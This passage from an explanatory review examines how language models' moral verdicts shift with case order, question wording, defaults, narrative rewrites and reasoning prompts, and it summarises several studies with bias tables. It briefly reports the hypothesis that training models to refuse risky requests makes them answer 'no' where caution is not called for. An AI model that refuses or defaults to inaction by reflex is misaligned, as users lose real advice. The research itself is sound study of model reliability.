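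On average, the models kept £0.36 in the simplest single-choice version and £7.28 in the simplest series. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14. Two of the eleven models, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen-Max, kept nothing in any version. The average fell to £4.86 in the last version, which also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock.

Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model's answer to a one-off question may not predict what it will do over a series of choices. They are not evidence of an order effect, because the study did not compare the same cases in two orders. The question also changed, from "What would you choose to do?" to how much the model would spend on the current trial, and that alone could have made the models less generous.

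Vitali and Banaji changed the order of questions within a conversation, although the questions were about probability. In their scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They told the model that one of them had performed surgery and asked for the chance that this person was the doctor. Some conversations began with a question about what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, and others ended with it.

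When the general question came first, Claude rated it certain in all 210 conversations that the doctor had operated. When the general question came last, Claude's typical estimate was 95%. GPT-4o's estimates also depended on the order, and so did people's, though less strongly. The models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, certainty would be right. So for Claude, answering the general question first seems to have made the later estimate more consistent with its other answers. As with Anna's judgments of Push and Switch, a change caused by order is not always a mistake.

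### The models in these studies

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Oh and Demberg | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B, two versions of OLMo, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Himmelreich | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o3 |
| Vitali and Banaji | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Centaur 70B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and 72B, Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

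All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026. Wasson and colleagues used the most recent models as a group, but turned off their ability to reason before answering because the probabilities could not otherwise be read. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide these probabilities. The largest of the four models in Oh and Demberg's study was the most consistent overall, as was GPT-5.2 in Wasson and colleagues' study. Current models may therefore be less sensitive to the order of options, but these experiments can't confirm it.

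### How to test Switch and Push

*Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of whether models recommend deception, presented each dilemma on its own. It lists this as a limitation because verdicts might shift if a dilemma followed others.

The basic experiment would have the model rate Switch and then Push in half of the conversations, and Push and then Switch in the other half. The first case and the model's rating of it would remain in the conversation when it rates the second.

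Yes-or-no verdicts would probably hide any order effect. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all judged flipping the switch permissible when they saw Switch alone. If a model's approval merely weakened after it saw Push, it would still answer "yes". Researchers should use the seven-point scale from the philosophers' experiments, or read the probability of each answer where the company allows it. The scale would have to run in each direction half the time, so that position bias doesn't distort the ratings.

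An experiment would need to repeat each order many times to measure the noise floor, and it should alternate the two orders to guard against the kind of drift that Himmelreich found. But a hundred replies from one model can't be treated like replies from a hundred people, because they may all depend on a quirk of a single prompt. Using several wordings of each case would reduce this problem. New stories with the same structure would also help, because models have probably learned from many discussions of the trolley problem, and perhaps from papers about how the order of its cases affects people.

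Researchers could also run a test on models that is impossible with people. Before asking about Switch, they could show the model Push without asking for a verdict, or replace its verdict on Push with the opposite one. If the model rated Switch worse only when the conversation contained a condemnation of pushing, consistency with that verdict would explain the effect. If reading about Push had the same effect without any verdict, consistency with an earlier answer could not explain it. Other conversations could start with an unrelated story, to check that the effect comes from Push and not from answering a second question.

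## Do language models' moral verdicts change with wording and default?

Many language models tend to answer "no" to a moral question even when the question is reworded so that "no" means the opposite. Many also tend to recommend doing nothing, whatever the consequences. Rewriting an everyday dilemma in more neutral language changes about a quarter of models' verdicts, but some of those changes may be reasonable.

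### Answering "no" and doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 for two biases. A model with a yes–no bias tends to give the same answer even when the question is reworded so that the answer means the opposite. A model with an omission bias tends to prefer not acting, even when the default is reversed so that not acting has the opposite result.

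It is easy to mistake one bias for the other because "no" usually means not acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates them with someone who is on an important call when their roommate needs help. To reverse the default, suppose that the person is already sitting with the roommate when the call is about to start. Each situation allows two questions, and the table shows how three simple models would answer them:

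| Situation | Question | Always helps | Never acts | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Leave the call to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Stay on the call instead of helping? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Stay and help instead of joining? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first question alone cannot distinguish a model that never acts from one that always says "no", but adding the second question can. Reversing the default shows whether a model's verdict depends on the roommate's interests or only on which option leaves things as they are.

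#### Comparison with people

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen of these set the benefits of an act against a moral rule. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes them as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought.

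In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule. This helps rule out the explanation that the models were simply following moral rules, because a model that did so would often refuse to act but would act when a rule required it.

In the group dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. According to 404 Media, the models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Averaging the two cases would hide the fact that the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism required no action.

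For the second study, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions and recruited new participants. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants, while Dolan reports 474 for the published version. The models again preferred inaction more than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" when the question changed but the situation stayed the same. The preprint names GPT-4o as an exception to the preference for "no".

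The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. The models also showed omission bias in these dilemmas, but people did not.

404 Media gives the paired questions as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA is short for the forum's name. If the questions took that form, a model could answer "no" to both without contradicting itself, because both doing X and not doing X may be fine. For example, it's fine to spend Saturday with either a friend or a partner. The everyday dilemmas are therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than the second study, although this doesn't explain why the models' gap was so much larger than people's.

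#### Where the preference for "no" might come from

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree too readily, and found that they leaned towards "no" instead. Turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models favoured "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement, so the word itself seems to matter.

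A preference for "no" could also come from its position, since "no" usually comes last in "yes or no" and Oh and Demberg showed that models can favour a place in a list. Or a model might lean towards disapproval, which "no" often expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists stance, position, word and verdict as separate components of the bias. The preference for "no" is not universal, since GPT-4o mini leaned towards "yes" in Himmelreich's version of Switch.

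Cheung and colleagues' fourth study asked whether chat training was responsible. A company first trains a language model to predict text, and then trains it further to behave as a helpful assistant, partly by using people's ratings of its replies. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1:

- the pretrained model, before any chat training;
- the chat version;
- Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

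Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as its company and users wanted had paradoxically caused these biases.

This is good evidence that chat training introduced the biases in Llama 3.1, since the versions share the same pretraining. But it comes from one family of models, and a model can lack these biases without being consistent. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would favour neither "no" nor inaction, but its advice would be worthless. Centaur's results are also less surprising given that it was trained on people's choices, and people showed no yes–no bias in these studies.

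The study doesn't identify which part of chat training matters. One plausible guess is that training chatbots to turn down risky requests also makes them more likely to say "no" to questions where that is not the cautious answer. Researchers could test this by measuring both biases at several points during training, before and after the model learns to refuse requests.

### Reversing the default in 218 dilemmas

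In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) present OMIT, a larger test of omission bias. Each of its 218 dilemmas has two versions with the same possible outcomes but opposite defaults.

In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies on the road badly injured and in pain. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the "action" version, the friend is waiting for the driver's approval, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the "omission" version, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

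A "no" means that the driver does nothing in either version. In the action version the deer goes on suffering, and in the omission version it dies quickly. Looking at both answers together therefore separates a view about the deer from a preference for doing nothing:

| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both versions | Consistent |
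| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

The omission bias rate is the share of dilemmas on which a model answers "no" twice. The action bias rate is the share on which it answers "yes" twice, and the frame-consistent rate is the share on which it favours the same outcome both times. The three rates add up to 100%. Calculating them doesn't require deciding which outcome is morally better.

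#### Results by model

Lee and colleagues tested eight models, and five more (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and GLM-4.6) in an appendix. Each model saw the two versions separately and could answer only "yes" or "no".

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
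| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

A model that chose each answer by coin toss would show omission bias on 25% of the dilemmas, action bias on 25%, and consistency on the remaining 50%. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B were consistent on fewer than half, because they answered "no" so often that their two answers to a dilemma usually contradicted each other.

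Gemini 2.0 Flash has the second-lowest omission bias in the table but ranks only eighth of the 13 models for consistency. It favoured opposite outcomes in the two versions of 29% of the dilemmas, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose omission bias was almost three times as high. The difference is that when Gemini contradicted itself, it usually chose to act in both versions. In the deer case, it would tell a waiting friend to kill the deer but stop a friend who was about to kill it.

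Subtracting the action bias rate from the omission bias rate shows how far a model leans towards "no" overall. The difference is 54 points for Gemma 3 12B, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −16 for Gemini, which leaned towards "yes". It is about −3 for GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, so their contradictions ran in both directions and they had no general preference for inaction. A model can score close to zero and still often give contradictory advice, as Grok did on 27% of the dilemmas.

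Within each of the three families Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias. The rate fell from 55% to 30% for Gemma, from 49% to 11% for Llama and from 27% to 17% for Qwen. Three pairs are too few to establish that size is the reason, and Lee and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. Both Llama models are chat versions, so chat training alone doesn't determine how strong the bias is.

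#### What the rates measure

As in the roommate example, OMIT's questions always ask whether to intervene, so "no" always means doing nothing. A model that never acts and a model that always says "no" would both score 100% for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues had already found that models lean towards "no" for reasons unrelated to inaction, so some of the bias OMIT measures may be yes–no bias. Gemini's action bias could likewise be a tendency to say "yes". Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two kinds of bias.

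These rates also come from unusually difficult dilemmas. Lee and colleagues began with 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection and had GPT-5 write the paired versions. GPT-4.1 mini then judged each pair from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and care ethics. They kept a dilemma only if GPT-4.1 mini consistently favoured the act from at least one perspective and consistently opposed it from at least one other. The eight main models showed omission bias on about 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with about 12% of the rejected ones. For the five additional models, the averages were 17% and 6%. Like position bias, omission bias seems strongest when there is no obvious answer.

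Lee and colleagues don't report a noise floor, so some contradictions may be due to chance. But random variation would not produce more pairs of "no" answers than pairs of "yes" answers unless the model already leaned towards "no", so it can't explain the large gaps between the two rates. The study also had no human participants, so the evidence that models prefer inaction more than people do still comes from Cheung and colleagues.

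The researchers also tried four prompts intended to reduce the bias, two of which made it worse on average.

### Rewriting everyday dilemmas

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell a story rather than ask a yes-or-no question, with irrelevant details and some indication of whose side they are on. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" to test how much such features affect models' moral verdicts.

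GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post. They could find the narrator at fault, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then produced 11 altered versions of every post:

- **Surface edits** (three versions) removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant remark about something like the weather.
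- **Viewpoint rewrites** (two versions) retold the story without Reddit slang, either in the first person or in the third person with the narrator as "the main person".
- **Persuasive edits** (six versions) added a sentence meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The last column gives the share of original posts for which those three runs did not all give the same verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use this share as the noise floor.

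| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint rewrites | Persuasive edits | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

On average, surface edits changed no more verdicts than the noise floor, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they act like random noise. But this noise floor is too high for the comparison. Suppose a model gives one verdict on a post 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will not all agree 27% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the majority of those three only about 12% of the time. The flip rates come from single runs on the altered posts, so they should be compared with the second rate.

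For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the comparable noise floor is always between one-third and two-thirds of the published one. This corrected floor is roughly 3% to 6% on average and 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1, so surface edits probably changed some verdicts, though not many. The correction also slightly increases the estimated effect of the viewpoint rewrites.

Across all 11 kinds of edit, 58% of the verdict changes either cleared a narrator (the person asking) whom the model had blamed or blamed one it had cleared. Verdicts changed most often where the model had originally blamed everyone or no one, and where its verdict had varied between repeated runs.

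#### The effect of viewpoint

The original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrites kept the narrator's viewpoint, but they still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Third-person rewrites changed 27.3%. Most of the 24.3% figure must therefore come from something both kinds of rewrite have in common, rather than from the change in viewpoint.

Several differences could explain this. Both rewrites removed the slang and any mention of Reddit, and both reworded the whole post instead of a single sentence. The models also received different instructions and labels. They judged the original post using the forum's own categories, such as "You're the Asshole", while the labels for the rewrites described people as "at fault" or "in the wrong". The instructions defined the forum's categories in terms of fault too, but the words are not equivalent in ordinary use. For example, someone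 who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but most people would not call them an asshole.

An experiment could separate these influences by changing one at a time. An easy first step would be to give the models the original posts with the "at fault" labels.

#### Persuasive sentences

Adding a sentence about the narrator's own attitude sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. In one post, a man wrote that caffeine gave his girlfriend severe anxiety. When she asked him to make her Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Given the original post, three of the four models blamed no one and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The altered version replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", although his actions were the same in both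 versions.

Across all the posts, sentences in which the narrator claimed to be right raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. The first result doesn't fit the common worry that chatbots simply agree with their users.

### Changing the format of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. In the standard format, the model gave a verdict and then explained it. In one variation, it gave the explanation first. In another, they moved the same instructions to the system prompt, a message that developers use to set a chatbot's behaviour before the user writes anything. In the third, the model received only the post, with no list of verdicts, and GPT-4.1 mini classified its reply.

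On 100 unaltered posts, the share of verdicts that differed from the standard format was:

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All models | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The paper concludes that format matters more than any change to the story. The measured effects of format are larger, but they come from a different mix of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested format on 100 posts, with equal numbers on which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The 100 posts therefore include a much larger share of borderline cases, on which any change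 would have a larger effect. A fair comparison would apply the edits and the format changes to the same posts, and measure the noise floor on those posts too.

Even so, it's hard to attribute GPT-4.1's 39% to the choice of posts. The model was the most consistent of the four when asked the same question again, and moving the instructions added no information about who did what. Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts when the format changed.

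Some of the apparent flips behind the 55% figure must be disagreements about what a reply meant. GPT-4.1 mini had to sort free-form advice into five categories, and it agreed with two human readers on only 48% and 56% of a test set. The readers agreed with each other on 68%. The classifications were much more reliable on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. Without instructions, 775 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 100 went the other way.

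Models that readily blamed narrators when told to judge were much more likely to offer sympathy and practical suggestions when they received only the story. Experiments that supply a list of verdicts may therefore be a poor way to predict what advice people get, because most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot don't supply one.

### Which changes are really irrelevant?

As with the disease problem, a changed verdict is a mistake only if the two versions should get the same answer, and that is much clearer for some of these changes than for others.

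The strongest case is reversing the question without changing the situation. Whether to leave the call and whether to stay on it are the same decision, so someone who answers "no" to both has given no advice. Moving the instructions to the system prompt is nearly as clear a case. Their location is no reason to blame a different person, even if a developer might expect a model to follow instructions more strictly there.

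If a verdict changes when the explanation is asked for first, the change is less clearly a mistake. Someone who writes down the reasons on both sides may notice something they had missed and sensibly change their mind. The verdicts in the two formats would still differ, but the wrong one might be the one given before the explanation.

#### Defaults

Reversing the default can change the moral question in two ways. First, many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. A driver with this view might refuse to order the killing of the deer, yet see no duty to stop a friend from killing it. The driver would then be following a principle by answering "no" both times. Lee and colleagues assume that any ethical perspective, applied consistently, favours the same outcome in both versions. That assumption is reasonable for utilitarianism, but not for every view that treats doing harm and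 allowing it differently.

A default can also be evidence about what to do. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises going ahead with surgery if it is already scheduled, but not arranging it if it isn't. They stipulate that the patient's condition is the same in both cases, but in real life an operation is usually scheduled because a doctor thought it was needed. Likewise, the friend who is about to kill the deer has decided that this is the right thing to do, while the friend who is waiting has not. The instructions for writing OMIT's dilemmas exclude anyone with authority over the decision-maker, because a model might say "no" out of deference. But they allow defaults set by a hospital ethics committee, whose decision is surely some evidence.

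*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging any cognitive bias partly by its results in the world, because people's mental shortcuts often work well. Leaving things as they are is often a good rule for an adviser who knows little about a situation that others have already thought about.

These defences could justify some preference for the default in some dilemmas, but not answering "no" twice on half of them, as Llama 3.1 8B did. They also don't explain why people showed less omission bias than the models in Cheung and colleagues' studies, since people have the same reasons to respect a default. Researchers could stop the default from serving as evidence by saying that a coin toss or a software error had set it. If a model still preferred the default, the distinction between acting and allowing would be the only remaining defence.

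#### Viewpoint and self-description

A narrator's style can carry information too. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so the same facts deserve more trust when they come from a neutral narrator. Tone may also hint at how the narrator behaved at the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that even their content-preserving rewrites may subtly alter who seems responsible or what someone seems to have intended. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

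After the viewpoint rewrites, the models were less likely to blame one party alone and more likely to blame everyone or no one. One possible reason is that the original wording encouraged them to take sides in a way the neutral wording did not. If so, the flips reveal a weakness in the verdicts on the original posts, and the verdicts on the rewritten versions may be better.

Several of the persuasive edits add evidence about the narrator ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") or the other party ("They've done this kind of thing before"). A report that most friends disapprove is weaker evidence, but it is still relevant because the friends may know things that the post leaves out. It would be strange if a model ignored all of this.

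"I don't think I did anything wrong here" is harder to classify. It might suggest that the man doesn't listen, which would make his girlfriend's complaint about the tea more believable. But what he thought afterwards doesn't change how polite his question to her was. The sentence could reasonably shift a verdict about his character a little, but it shouldn't change a verdict about whether he should have asked the question.

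Comparing the models with human readers would help settle these doubtful cases. Reviewers checked whether the altered posts kept the same conflict, but nobody asked people to judge who was at fault in each version. If careful readers also changed a quarter of their verdicts after the viewpoint rewrites, the rewrites probably altered something relevant, or people share the models' sensitivity to style. If readers hardly changed their verdicts, it would be much harder to argue that the models were responding to evidence.

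## Does thinking longer make moral verdicts steadier?

Asking people to reflect before they judge a moral case changes some of their verdicts, but experiments have not found that it makes the verdicts less sensitive to order or wording. Language models contradict themselves less often if they reason before they answer, at least when the default is reversed. But some ways of making a model reconsider cause it to contradict itself more often, and a model that learned to argue better became steadier in only one respect.

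### Telling people to reflect

In the 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomly assigned half of the respondents to a reflection condition. These respondents were told at the start that the researchers particularly wanted considered answers. After each case, they were instructed to think about its moral dimensions, including arguments for and against the act, and about how they might respond to "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". The text stayed on the screen, and the question appeared only after 15 seconds. Respondents could then take as long as they liked. The other half received no instructions about how to think.

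The request to imagine other versions gave philosophers an even stronger hint that a case like Push might follow Switch. It could also reduce the effect of wording, since someone who reads that 200 of 800 people will be saved can work out that 600 will die.

Median response times rose considerably:

| Problem | No instructions | Reflection condition |
|---|---|---|
| First trolley case | 49 seconds | 98 seconds |
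| Second trolley case | 34 seconds | 66 seconds |
| First disaster problem | 45 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Second disaster problem | 33 seconds | 59 seconds |

The increase was larger than the compulsory 15 seconds in every row, so people typically did more than wait for the question to appear. They may have spent some of the extra time reading the longer instructions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced order effects in the trolley cases, or wording and order effects in the disaster problems. They also found no sign that it helped philosophers more than other academics.

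Reflection did change how people judged the cases. In the reflection condition, 39% of respondents gave their two trolley cases the same score, compared with 54% of the others, partly because those who reflected judged Drop more harshly. The reported regression coefficient implies a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of order on that case. They also rated Push slightly worse, while their ratings of Switch did not detectably change. This fits poorly with Greene's dual-process theory, which links deliberation with counting lives, because people who had more time to deliberate were less willing to accept killing one person to save five in Drop and Push. The result also makes it unlikely that respondents simply ignored the instructions.

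The experiment can rule out a large benefit of reflection, but not a small one. Reading Push or Drop first multiplied the odds of an equal score by about 2.6. Judging by the power that the paper reports for similar comparisons, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if reflection had removed this effect, but would probably have missed a reduction from 2.6 to 1.8. The evidence on wording is stronger because the effect is larger. The researchers would almost certainly have detected a drop in its odds ratio from about 7 to 3.

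There is much less evidence about whether reflection helps philosophers in particular. Testing this requires comparing reflection's influence on the order effect in philosophers with its influence in other academics. The paper gives 1.23 as the odds ratio it could reliably detect, but because of how it codes the variables, that number must be raised to the eighth power for this comparison, which gives about 5. Order multiplied philosophers' odds of an equal score by only about 1.8. Even if reflection had eliminated the order effect in philosophers and done nothing for other academics, the test would probably have missed it.

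Respondents rated the first case before they saw the second, and nobody asked them to consider both cases together and then revise their ratings. Doing so would be closer to how philosophers work, and it might remove some of the order effect.

### The reflection defence

Weinberg and colleagues coined the term "reflection defence" for a common reply to experiments of this kind. As *Restrictionism and Reflection* (2012) describes it, the defence holds that philosophers are interested only in intuitions that result from careful reflection on the details of a case and the concepts it involves, and that experimenters have not yet adequately studied such intuitions.

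Under the reflection defence, unlike the expertise defence, whether a verdict counts depends on how carefully someone reached it, not on whether they are a professor or a layperson. Weinberg and colleagues point out that this defence works only if careful verdicts are free of the problems that experimenters found in ordinary ones. A philosopher who uses it therefore needs evidence that reflection helps.

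Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) looked for such evidence in five studies with more than 1,800 participants, reported in *On Second Thought*. People primed to reflect carefully made the same judgments about philosophical cases as people under the usual experimental conditions. Kneer and colleagues conclude that the defence is misguided.

Their result is a serious problem for the defence. If ordinary verdicts are biased in some direction and careful verdicts are the same, the careful verdicts are biased too. But comparing overall judgments gives only indirect evidence about stability. If haste makes some people too harsh and others too lenient, reflection could correct both groups without changing the average. The 2015 experiment gives more direct evidence on order effects because it varied both reflection and order.

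A defender could also argue that telling philosophers to reflect makes little difference because they do it anyway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple maths problems for which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. But if philosophers do reflect anyway, the order effects in the group without instructions are already effects on reflective verdicts, so the argument wouldn't help the defender.

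The better reply is that a minute of thought differs from years of it. A philosopher who works on the trolley problem for a decade compares the cases with dozens of others, reads objections, argues with colleagues and returns to the question long after forgetting which case came first. None of these experiments assigned people to do anything similar. The closest evidence is the 2015 comparison of philosophers with and without stable opinions, which was too weak to show whether such reflection helps. The claim that years of reflection make a verdict steadier is therefore untested.

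That claim protects less of philosophy than the original defence did. Philosophers often introduce a new case and rely on a verdict about it on the same page, expecting readers to agree without months of thought, so experiments in which people reflect for a minute or two are a reasonable test of that practice.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that people who want to reduce bias should try other methods, such as changing how choices are presented or training with feedback and social support. But critics of the expertise defence have pointed out that feedback on moral verdicts is scarce.

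### Models that reason before answering

Companies now train many language models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of these reasoning models on 1,200 Reddit posts, most of them edited versions, and varied how they asked for the verdict. The models' verdicts changed 19.4% of the time overall. The rate was 17.2% for o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude with extended thinking, 18.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

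For comparison, the ordinary models changed 22% to 28% of their verdicts between any two of the formats that supplied a list of verdicts. The reasoning models look slightly steadier, but the comparison is loose because the figures for the ordinary models come from 100 unedited posts and there is no noise floor for the reasoning models. The results show that reasoning doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to format, but not how much reasoning reduces it. A direct test would give the same posts to the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

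Giving even a short explanation first can change a model's verdict, as reflection did for people in the 2015 study. On the same 100 unedited posts, the ordinary models blamed everyone or no one 20.5% of the time when they explained themselves first and 15.2% when they gave the verdict first. This difference doesn't show that explaining first made their verdicts more stable.

#### Self-checking and harder cases

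Three of the reasoning models show their reasoning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model search 9,831 of these reasoning texts for signs of self-checking, such as testing a conclusion against the facts of the post or considering another interpretation. It found such signs in 45.8% of the texts.

Models gave less stable verdicts on posts where they checked themselves. When a model checked itself on a post in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never checked itself. Models also agreed with each other much less on the posts that prompted the most checking.

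It would be easy to conclude that checking makes a model change its mind for no good reason. But models may simply check themselves more when a dilemma is hard, and hard dilemmas produce unstable verdicts anyway. Patients who have seen five doctors are sicker on average than patients who have seen one, but that doesn't mean the doctors made them ill. An invented example shows how large a gap this could create:

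| | 100 hard dilemmas | 100 clear dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas on which the model checks itself | 80 | 10 |
| Chance that its verdicts agree, with or without checking | 35% | 80% |

In this example, checking has no effect on the verdicts. Yet the verdicts agree on 36 of the 90 dilemmas with checking (28 hard and 8 clear), or 40%, and on 79 of the 110 without it (7 hard and 72 clear), or 72%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a gap of about this size.

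Their data support this explanation. When one model checked itself on a post, other models did too 85.2% of the time, so the post seems to trigger the checking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say this too, but they also call QwQ-32B's reasoning "performative" because it checked itself often, cycled through alternatives and still had the least stable verdicts. The link between frequent checking and unstable verdicts could easily be a coincidence, since there are only three models to compare and they differ in many other ways. A better test would run one model several times on the same post and compare the runs in which it checked itself with those in which it didn't.

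### Four prompts for reducing omission bias

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem of harder cases by giving the same dilemmas to the same models with different prompts. The eight main models in their study of omission bias first answered the 218 pairs of dilemmas with a bare "yes" or "no". They then answered them again with each of four prompts:

- **Reason first:** think step by step, then answer.
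- **Principle first:** state a general moral position on the situation in one sentence, without the words "yes" or "no", then apply it to the question.
- **Argue the opposite:** give a tentative answer, state the best case for the opposite answer in one sentence, then give a final answer.
- **Imagine the reversal:** give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed and judge that version afresh, then give a final answer to the original question.

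The table shows the averages.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason first | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue the opposite | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the reversal | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Reasoning before answering reduced omission bias in all eight models. In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered without reasoning, it would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was about to be submitted. When it reasoned first, it decided both times that the patients' need for the medicine mattered most, so it answered "no" to reporting and "yes" to withdrawing the report.

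Reasoning removed the models' overall preference for "no" but only about a fifth of their contradictions, so average consistency improved less than the fall in omission bias suggests. With bare answers, the models contradicted themselves on about 36% of the dilemmas, mostly by answering "no" both times. With reasoning, they contradicted themselves on about 28%, and were equally likely to answer "yes" both times or "no" both times. Llama 3.1 70B's consistency even fell from 84% to 75%, because it answered "yes" both times much more often.

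The average for the principle-first prompt is skewed by one extreme result. Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias rose from 49% to 90%, so the prompt made it answer "no" to almost everything. Among the other seven models, average omission bias fell from 27% to 11%, and consistency rose from 66% to 76%, slightly more than with reasoning first. Stating a principle seems to help most models, but a developer would have to test it on each one.

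#### Why a second thought can make things worse
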